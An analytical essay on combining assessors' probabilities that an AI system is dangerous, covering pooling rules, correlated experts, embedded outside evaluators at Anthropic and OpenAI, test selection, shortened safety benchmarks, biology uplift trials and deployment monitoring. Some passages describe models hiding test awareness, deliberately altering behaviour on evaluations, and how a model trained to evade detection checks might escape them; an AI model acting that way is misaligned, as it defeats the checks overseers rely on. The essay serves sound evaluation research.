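Suppose two assessors start from a 1% probability that an AI is dangerous, and each reports evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11. If their evidence is independent given whether the AI is dangerous, the pooled odds are 121/99, a probability of 55%. If they read the same test results, the second assessor adds nothing, so the pooled odds are 11/99 and the probability stays at the 10% that one assessor would give.

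Multiplying the two assessors' posterior odds is a tempting shortcut, but it gives 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81, or 1.2%. This is far below what either of them said, although both found evidence of danger. Each assessor's posterior odds already contain the prior odds of 1/99, so the product counts a strong prior against danger twice. Dividing by the prior odds once gives (1/81)/(1/99) = 121/99 again. For n assessors with the same prior and separate evidence:

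pooled odds = product of the n posterior odds / (prior odds)ⁿ⁻¹

When assessors have different priors, their posteriors can be misleading. If the second assessor had started at 20% and come down to 10%, their evidence would have a likelihood ratio of 0.44, which favours safety. An analyst with a 1% prior would then arrive at 4.7%, even though both assessors said 10%. An assessor who publishes a probability should therefore publish the prior as well.

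Most real assessors share some of their evidence. Let L₁ and L₂ be their two likelihood ratios, and S the likelihood ratio of the evidence that both saw. If their private evidence is conditionally independent, the analyst has to divide out one copy of the shared part:

pooled LR = L₁ × L₂ / S

| LR of the shared evidence | LR of each assessor's private evidence | Pooled LR | Probability of danger |
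|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 121 | 55% |
| 2 | 5.5 | 60.5 | 38% |
| 5.5 | 2 | 22 | 18% |
| 11 | 1 | 11 | 10% |
| 22 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.3% |

Both assessors give a probability of 10% in every row. In the last row, they share strong evidence of danger, but each has privately found some evidence of safety, so the pooled probability is below 10%.

### Linear and geometric averaging

An analyst who doesn't know what the assessors saw has to use a general formula. For example, suppose two assessors share a 1% prior, and one raises it to 2% and the other to 20%.

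Linear pooling takes an average of the probabilities, with weights w that add up to 1:

pooled probability = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂

Equal weights give 11%. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, describe a theorem that applies when there are at least three possible states of the world. It shows that linear pooling is the only rule that preserves unanimous opinions and makes the pooled probability of an event depend only on the assessors' probabilities for that event. They think linear pooling can fairly represent a group's opinions, but is not a good way to use the group's evidence.

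One reason is that the pooled probability depends on whether new evidence arrives before or after averaging. Suppose both assessors learn of a further positive test with a likelihood ratio of 8. If they update first, their probabilities rise to 14% and 67%, which average 40%. If the analyst averages first and then updates, the result is 50%. Dietrich and List warn that someone could manipulate the pooled opinion by choosing when to disclose information, and a company that holds back test results is in a good position to do this.

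Linear pooling is still correct in one situation, when the analyst believes that exactly one assessor has the right model of the system and weights each assessor by the probability that theirs is right. The average then follows from the law of total probability.

Geometric pooling, also called logarithmic pooling, averages the logarithms of the probabilities and rescales the results to add up to 1. For a yes-or-no question, this is the same as:

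pooled odds = (odds₁)^w₁ × (odds₂)^w₂

With equal weights, odds of 1/49 and 1/4 give pooled odds of √(1/49 × 1/4) = 1/14, a probability of 6.7%. Multiplying both assessors' odds by 8 multiplies the pooled odds by 8, so updating before or after pooling gives the same answer. Dietrich and List consider the rule suitable when everyone has the same information but interprets it differently.

The weakness of geometric pooling is that one extremely confident assessor can dominate the result. If one assessor says 20% and another says one in a million, the geometric pool is 0.05%, while the linear average is 10%. If any assessor says exactly zero, the geometric pool is also zero, whatever the others say.

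### Multiplying and extremizing

Multiplicative pooling is for assessors with separate evidence. It uses the formula for n assessors given above, and Dietrich and List derive the same correction for the prior. In the common example, the pooled odds are (1/49 × 1/4)/(1/99) = 99/196, or a probability of 34%. This is higher than either assessor's figure, as it should be, because each has evidence of danger that the other lacks. An average cannot exceed the highest individual figure.

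*Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) proposes a family of rules. The simplest, known as upco, multiplies the probabilities without the correction. Under upco, two people who each say 60% move to 69%, which makes sense if both started at 50% and learned different things. But two people who each give a fair die a 1 in 6 chance of landing on six would move to 1 in 26, though neither has learned anything. In the example of danger, upco gives 0.5%.

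Upco does better when the question is about a rate. Pettigrew and Weisberg show in *Pooling, Products, and Priors* that it is specially suited to hypotheses about chances. Suppose two evaluators both start by considering every rate of misbehaviour equally likely. One then sees misbehaviour in 2 of 50 runs, and the other sees it in 6 of a different 50. Their probabilities for a rate x are proportional to x²(1 − x)⁴⁸ and x⁶(1 − x)⁴⁴. The product is x⁸(1 − x)⁹², which is what a single evaluator with the same prior would have after seeing misbehaviour in 8 of 100 runs. Counting the flat prior twice does no harm, but if both evaluators had watched the same 50 runs, the product would be wrong because it would count those runs twice.

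Extremizing lies between averaging and multiplying. The analyst takes the geometric average and moves it further from a starting point, by a factor a:

pooled odds = prior odds × (average odds / prior odds)ᵃ

Setting a = 1 gives geometric pooling, and a = n gives multiplicative pooling. If the assessors' evidence follows the earlier model of equally correlated normal scores, the right value of a equals the effective number of tests. Two assessors whose evidence correlates at 0.5 have an effective number of 1.33, which gives 12% in the example.

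Forecasters usually extremize away from 50%, which amounts to assuming even prior odds. Satopää and colleagues (2014) found that an extremized geometric average of odds made forecasts more accurate. For a rare danger, though, extremizing away from 50% moves the pooled estimate in the wrong direction.

| Rule | Probability of danger from reports of 2% and 20% | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 11% | One assessor is right, but nobody knows which |
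| Geometric | 6.7% | Same evidence, different interpretations |
| Multiplicative, corrected for the prior | 34% | Separate evidence, same prior |
| Upco | 0.5% | Separate evidence, even prior odds |
| Extremized from the 1% prior, a = 1.33 | 12% | Partly shared evidence, same prior |
| Extremized from 50%, a = 1.33 | 2.9% | Partly shared evidence, even prior odds |

The answers differ by a factor of more than 60, and nothing in the two reports shows which one is right. In principle, an analyst could treat the two opinions as test results and calculate how probable that pair is if the system is dangerous and how probable it is if the system is safe. Dietrich and List call this approach natural from a strict Bayesian viewpoint but doubt that a group could find, or agree on, the detailed model it requires.

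### The limit on correlated experts

Asking more experts helps less than people tend to expect. As with tests, any number of equally good experts whose errors correlate at 0.5 provide less information than two independent ones. Clemen and Winkler warn that the value of each added source can fall very rapidly. Just three experts whose errors correlate at 0.2 provide as much information as 2.14 independent ones, so a company should usually choose a few reviewers who work differently over many who work alike.

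This limit applies to the experts' stated estimates, not to the evidence behind them. Suppose ten experts each estimate how often a model misbehaves from 100 runs, of which 50 are the same for everyone and 50 are private. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.5. Together they have seen 550 different runs, but the average of their estimates is only as precise as an estimate from 182 runs. This is because the shared runs make up half of every expert's sample, so they get half the weight in the average, however many experts there are. Someone with access to the runs could weight all 550 equally and get a more precise estimate.

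### Asking what the others will say

*Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* shows how to recover some of that lost information without seeing the runs. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts the average estimate of the others. Asa Palley and Jack Soll developed the method, which they call pivoting.

A simple model shows why the second question helps. Let θ be the true rate of misbehaviour, s the rate in the shared runs, and w the weight that each expert gives to private runs. With many experts, the private samples average out to θ, so the average estimate f is:

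f = (1 − w) × s + w × θ

To predict the others' estimates, an expert uses the shared rate and has to guess what the others saw privately. The best guess is the expert's own estimate. The average prediction g is therefore:

g = (1 − w) × s + w × f

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives f − g = w × (θ − f), so:

θ = f + (f − g) / w

Suppose the shared runs show misbehaviour 20% of the time, the true rate is 40% and w is one half. The average estimate is then 30%, and the average prediction is 25%. The formula gives 30% + 5%/0.5 = 40%, the true rate. If the analyst doesn't know w, the cautious choice is to set it to 1, which is called minimal pivoting. Here that gives 35%, which corrects half of the error. Rilling (2024) proposes a more aggressive correction in *Neutral Pivoting*.

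Palley's *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared* tested the method in three experiments. The first controlled what information people shared, and the other two used real forecasting problems. Minimal pivoting could significantly outperform the plain average. But Palley and Soll's *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared* found, in an experiment on estimating a coin's bias, that minimal pivoting worked best when the true bias was close to 0.5 and less well near 0 or 1.

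That is discouraging for AI danger, where the probabilities are often small. Minimal pivoting can even give a negative probability. If assessors average 3% and expect the others to average 8%, it gives −2%. The method also relies on having enough assessors for their private evidence to average out, and an AI company rarely has more than a handful. The second question may still be worth asking, because it prompts assessors to think about which of their evidence others have seen.

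### Outside evaluators inside Anthropic

In autumn 2026, AI companies began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. One argument for this was that outsiders had all been examining models at the same stage. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that external evaluations often took place on the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development, however many evaluators had taken part.

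Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started receiving employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people use Anthropic's equipment, workspace and internal tools. Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company has no veto over publication.

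Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR used its access to study how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Over eleven weeks, METR conducted about fifteen staff interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. One benchmark analysis gave 1.9 times, which fell to 1.4 when models from every developer were included.

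Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In a letter to a British parliamentary committee, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, explained that the missing information could accelerate other AI developers. She declined to give the committee the unredacted report and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify.

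The same letter said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. That agreement adds little to METR's estimate, because both organisations looked largely at Anthropic's own data. METR's judgment is still a valuable check on how Anthropic interprets the data, but because of the redactions, readers cannot work out how strong the shared evidence was (S in the earlier formula).

In a May review, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's rating of "very low" risk from automated research if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It accepted the rating because of other evidence, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key area of research. Because METR relied on this other evidence, its agreement is worth much more than a second reading of the same report.

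In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of a later report and extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Since the two organisations shared so much evidence, their disagreement seems to be mostly about interpretation. A reader without further evidence should average their views on the threshold in some way rather than multiply them.

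### Outside evaluators inside OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced arrangements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. The team will look at training, evaluations and use inside the company.

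Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of a six-week project on OpenAI's alignment evaluations in unusual detail. Transluce will see a selection of those evaluations, many transcripts from earlier runs, safety documents and a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the staff, provides the devices and computing, and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but it does not pay Transluce.

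Apollo Research and Transluce have different questions to answer, so their findings should depend less on each other. But if OpenAI's records omit some kind of failure, both could miss it. Transluce may also use some of its own tools and evaluations on the available models, and those results would be more independent of OpenAI's. METR will be working at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a flaw in its methods could affect what the public believes about both companies.

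Restrictions on publishing also limit what readers can infer. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. A clean public report would look much the same whether or not Transluce had found a serious problem in one of those models, so the report's likelihood ratio for them is close to 1. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings and could reasonably reach a very different posterior. Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it will report which access requests OpenAI declined. Apollo Research also has the right to explain the limits of its work.

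According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers think OpenAI's new programme falls far short of the "employee level" access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it does not meet Altman's pledge, but welcomes the choice of evaluators and the investigations. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

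Evaluators with little access can miss a lot, as critics point out, but fuller access to a company's evidence also increases the overlap with the company's own assessment. Suppose an embedded evaluator's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 11, of which a factor of 5.5 comes from data already used in the company's published report. For someone who has read that report, the evaluator adds only a factor of 2. An outsider with entirely separate evidence would add more, even with a ratio of only 3.

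## Choosing evaluations for the information they add

When a company has some evaluation results and can run another evaluation, the value of each candidate depends on its incremental likelihood ratio, which is the likelihood ratio of the new result given the earlier results. By the chain rule, the odds are multiplied by this ratio. A test that largely repeats earlier ones has an incremental ratio near 1, however accurate it is by itself, so a candidate's published likelihood ratio is a poor guide to its value.

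### The value of the next test

In the basic invented example, the prior is 1% and test A has come back positive, so the probability of danger is 7.5%. The company can next run test B or test C. B has the same error rates as A and a correlation of 0.5 with it. C is weaker, with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.85, but it is conditionally independent of A. Alone, a positive on B has a likelihood ratio of 8 and a positive on C has a ratio of 4. After a positive on A, B's ratio falls to 1.64, while C's stays at 0.60/0.15 = 4. A positive on B would therefore raise the probability of danger to 11.7%, and a positive on C to 24%.

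A negative result would favour B, with a ratio of 0.10/0.45 = 0.22, compared with 0.40/0.85 = 0.47 for C. The company has to choose before it knows which result it will get, so it needs an average over both. Information theory provides one, called conditional mutual information:

I(D; B | A) = H(D | A) − H(D | A, B)

H is entropy, measured here in bits. A yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability p has an entropy of −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. The formula gives how much B's result reduces uncertainty about danger, on average, for someone who already knows A's result.

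At a probability of 7.5%, the uncertainty is 0.383 bits. B would come back positive 58% of the time and negative 42%, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.354 bits, so it would add about 0.030 bits of information. C would leave an average of 0.332 bits, so it would add 0.051.

| Information about danger, in bits | By itself | After a positive on A | After a negative on A | Average over A's results |
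|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test B | 0.0193 | 0.030 | 0.0018 | 0.0048 |
| Test C | 0.0075 | 0.051 | 0.0017 | 0.0070 |

By itself, B is worth more than twice as much as C. Once the company has run A, C is worth more than B on average, though the two are almost equal if A's result is negative.

### Adding to a clean suite

Clean results make the difference larger. Suppose a suite of five tests has a common-cause floor of 0.3, meaning that a shared fault lets 30% of dangerous systems pass every test. In total, 30.02% of dangerous systems get clean results on all five. Five more tests of the same kind would lower that only to 30.00001%. One test with a sensitivity of just 0.5 would halve it to 15%, provided that it doesn't have the same fault.

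With a 10% prior and a 10% false-positive rate for each test, the five clean results lower the probability of danger to 5.3%. Adding a clean result on the different test lowers it to 3.0%. A sixth clean result on the same kind of test as the first five would instead raise it slightly, from 5.3% to 5.9%, as extra clean results did in the earlier example of a shared fault.

The company should measure the new test's sensitivity on systems that the old suite misses, because overall sensitivity doesn't show whether the test escapes the fault. If it catches half of all dangerous systems but only 10% of those with the fault, 27% of dangerous systems will still pass every test, and a clean result on the new test will have a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.90 = 1. Some candidates for this measurement are the models with planted misbehaviour that existing audits failed to catch in auditing studies.

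### Greedy selection

With 30 candidate tests there are more than 140,000 possible sets of five, so checking every set quickly becomes impractical. A greedy procedure adds one test at a time:

1. For each candidate, calculate its conditional mutual information with danger, given the tests already chosen, and divide by its cost.
2. Add the affordable test with the highest figure, then recalculate the others.
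3. When the budget runs out, compare the whole set with the most informative single test that the company could have afforded, and keep whichever is better.

In the table, C adds about 1.5 times as much information as B on average, so after A the procedure picks C unless it costs more than about 1.5 times as much as B. The last step matters when buying a small evaluation would rule out a more informative one. Suppose the budget is $100,000, a trial that costs the full amount would give 0.1 bits, and a quick test that costs $1,000 would give 0.002 bits. The quick test gives twice as much information per dollar, but buying it leaves too little money for the trial.

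Krause and Guestrin (2012), in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, prove that if tests are conditionally independent given the hidden state, greedy selection provides at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the information in the best set of the same size when all tests cost the same. When costs differ, the guarantee for the simple procedure is half as large, but a slower version that tries every starting set of three tests restores the 63%.

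The proof relies on submodularity, a form of diminishing returns in which a test never adds more information to a large set than to a smaller set within it. Dependent tests can break this rule. In Krause and Guestrin's counterexample, one coin flip gives no information about whether two coins match, but both flips together determine the answer. Similarly, the two differently worded questions about what a system did during a task are informative only together, so a greedy evaluator would never ask either. An evaluator who notices such a pair can solve the problem by treating it as one candidate.

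An evaluator can also restore conditional independence by including shared causes, such as a grader's harshness, in the hidden state. But the guarantee then applies to information about danger and harshness together, so the procedure might use much of the budget to learn about the grader.

The guarantee doesn't extend to making better decisions, which is usually the aim. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014), by the same two researchers, shows that the value of tests for a decision doesn't always have diminishing returns, even when the tests are conditionally independent. Suppose the company will delay a release only if the probability of danger exceeds 10%. A positive on A alone gives 7.5% and a positive on C alone gives 3.9%, so neither test by itself could change the decision. Positives on both give 24%, which is enough to delay the release.

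### The best pair and the best single tests

Tables of individual accuracy can mislead even when all the tests are conditionally independent. *Pre-Selection of Independent Binary Features* (2012) describes two early results on choosing measurements for classification. Elashoff and colleagues showed that the two best individual measurements might not be the best pair, and Toussaint showed that the best pair might not include the best individual measurement. In 1974 Thomas Cover found a case in which the best pair is the worse of two measurements, taken twice.

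This can happen in the following hypothetical case. A system is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. Test X correctly classifies 80% of dangerous systems and 80% of safe ones. Test Y flags 55% of dangerous systems and no safe ones. Given whether the system is dangerous, the result of each run is independent of the others. The evaluator always chooses the more likely verdict.

| Runs | Share of verdicts that are wrong |
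|---|---|
| X once | 20% |
| Y once | 22.5% |
| X twice | 20% |
| X once and Y once | 14.5% |
| Y twice | 10.1% |

A second run of X doesn't help, because the verdict changes only if the runs disagree, in which case their results cancel out. A second run of Y catches many of the systems that the first run missed. Ranking the tests by information instead of error rate correctly favors Y here, since Y provides 0.35 bits and X provides 0.28.

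### When repeating a test helps

Repetition removes random noise but leaves shared bias. If one run of an evaluation has a random error with variance s² and a fixed fault adds an error with variance b², the average of n runs has:

error variance = b² + s²/n

With b = 5 and s = 10 percentage points, the typical error is 11.2 points for one run, 7.1 for four and 5.1 for a hundred. More runs can never bring it below 5. After the first few, the company would usually do better to change the prompts or the grader than to add more runs.

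When misbehaviour is rare and the grader is noisy, though, checking the same transcript again can add more information than checking a new one. Kontoyiannis and Lucena, in *Mutual Information, Synergy and Some Curious Phenomena for Simple Channels*, study an equivalent medical problem. A disease is either absent from a population or infects 2% of it, and the test is wrong 10% of the time. If both possibilities are equally likely beforehand, testing one person twice gives more information about which is true than testing two people once each.

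For an AI system that misbehaves in 2% of transcripts, positives on two different transcripts would have a combined likelihood ratio of only 1.35, because both are probably grader errors. Two positives on the same transcript would have a ratio of 2.6, but only if the grader's errors on the second reading are independent of its errors on the first. If the grader misunderstands the transcript in the same way both times, the second reading adds no information.

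### Shortened benchmarks

Many questions in ordinary benchmarks are redundant. In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 119 papers on more efficient testing. On some widely used benchmarks, including GSM8K and MMLU, fewer than 20% of the questions are enough to get results close to those of the full set. But they found no share of questions that could safely be removed from every benchmark, and a subset that preserves the overall ranking may still reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

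Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, studied eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items and up to 192 models. Item response theory, which comes from human testing, gives each item a difficulty and a discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates stronger from weaker test-takers. An item's information about a model is:

information = discrimination² × P × (1 − P)

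A test item that the model has a 50% chance of passing gives about five times as much information as an equally discriminating item that it has a 95% chance of passing. An adaptive test estimates the model's ability after every answer and then chooses the most informative item left.

About ten adaptive items were enough to estimate scores on three of the benchmarks, which cut the cost by 97–99%. The resulting rankings had correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 with the full rankings, and the errors in the scores were 18–34% smaller than with ten random items. By 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also built three fixed tests of 25 items each:

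| Fixed test of 25 items | Correlation with full ranking | With 25 random items |
|---|---|---|
| Strictness in refusing requests | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Harm that depends on context | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Whole benchmarks can be redundant too. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) analyzed the scores of 5,452 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. In models held out from the analysis, five well-chosen subjects explained 92% of the variance in the other scores, compared with 89% for five random subjects. In a much sparser collection of 83 models and 49 benchmarks, with two-thirds of the scores missing, no selection method was significantly better than choosing at random. One method's estimated correlations implied that five benchmarks would explain 76% of the variance, but its predictions were less accurate than giving every model the average score. An AI company has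 far fewer than 83 dangerous models to learn from, so its calculations of which test adds most could easily be just as wrong.

The goal of all these studies is to reproduce benchmark scores, not to detect danger. A benchmark that accurately predicts scores on the others suits Smola's purpose, but it may add almost no information to a suite that already contains them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that reproducing a full benchmark with a short test doesn't show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment.

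Shortening a benchmark can remove its most valuable items. Suppose 20% of dangerous models fail a particular item, but only one safe model in a thousand does. A failure then has a likelihood ratio of 200. If evaluators calibrate the benchmark on 192 safe models, there is an 83% chance that all of them pass the item. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues discarded items on which all models scored the same, which is sensible for comparing ordinary models but risky for finding a rare dangerous one. The savings from a short benchmark are still useful if the company spends them on a different kind of test and keeps the items that safe models almost never fail.

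### Two checks that miss different cases

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also measured how well two checks complement each other. One flags improbable patterns of answers, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones. The other compares a model's estimated ability with its earlier record. To test the checks, they told models they were being evaluated and instructed them to behave with maximum caution, either throughout the test or only on some items.

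When models were cautious throughout, the first check caught 35% of runs and the second caught 84%. If their misses were independent, the two together would catch about 1 − 0.65 × 0.16 = 90%. They caught at least 94%, so their misses overlapped less than they would if independent. However, the second check needs a trustworthy earlier record, and a model trained to evade both checks might be much harder to catch than one following an instruction.

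### Human uplift trials

According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), uplift usually means a change in what people can do because they have access to AI. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that static benchmarks, outside annotators and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour) all miss parts of it. A trial with human participants could measure something that all three methods miss.

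*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a biology laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use the internet either alone or with leading AI models without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, the novices attempted tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus. Only 4 of the 77 with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), even though AI models did very well on biology benchmarks.

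This is weaker evidence against uplift than it looks, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. With a 5% significance threshold, a non-significant result therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.64/0.95 = 0.67 for a doubling against no effect. Someone who thought the two equally likely would lower their probability of a doubling only from 50% to 40%.

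The detailed results are more informative than the headline result. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 monitored steps, and a later analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should aim for rich description instead of statistical power. Description can help explain why participants failed, but an evaluator also needs error rates to calculate a likelihood ratio.

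Trials can give false reassurance if participants underuse the AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard, notes that participants may not realise they can upload images of their experiments, and 40% of Hong and colleagues' AI group never did. A benchmark with a weak harness also understates what the AI can do, so both results could be falsely reassuring at once.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the transcripts and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so the novices' lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier. It also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, which makes the trial a poor guide to current systems.

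Some uplift studies overlap heavily with benchmarks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), the novices worked on established benchmarks, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, so a flawed question could affect both the trial and an automated evaluation that uses the same benchmark. A laboratory trial avoids that problem. But Hong and colleagues' trial can't show how often benchmarks and trials are both wrong, because measuring that would require results from both on many models whose real effect is known.

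### Internal activity and deployment

Two other kinds of evidence can escape faults that benchmarks share, though each has limits of its own.

| Evidence | Fault it may escape | Main limits | Independence from benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| More automated benchmarks | A flaw in one set of questions | Shared graders, harnesses and recognition of tests | Scores correlate strongly, but error correlations among dangerous systems are hard to measure |
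| Laboratory uplift trials | Questions that don't reflect practical work | Slow, few participants, underuse of the AI | Assumed, though one trial found a clear gap between the two |
| Analysis of internal activity | A model that hides what it is thinking | Hard to interpret, and may rely on a grading model | An assumption unless someone has counted shared misses |
| Deployment monitoring | Unrealistic test conditions | Comes after release and misses quiet harm | An assumption unless someone has counted shared misses |

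Internal analysis can detect that a model is aware of a test even when the model doesn't say so. But a grading model interpreted Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.2, so the grader's mistakes could affect both this evidence and the ordinary audits. The analysis also depends on the scenarios, because if none of them would prompt the model to misbehave, there may be nothing in its activity to find. Researchers could measure how independent internal analysis is from behavioural tests by running both on the same deliberately misaligned models and counting how many both methods miss.

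Deployment provides realistic conditions and far more data. Suppose a company's monitor checks a million conversations and flags no misbehaviour. If the monitor detects every case, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 per million. If it detects half of the cases at random, the limit is about 6 per million. If it never detects a certain kind of misbehaviour, the result puts no limit on how often that kind occurs.
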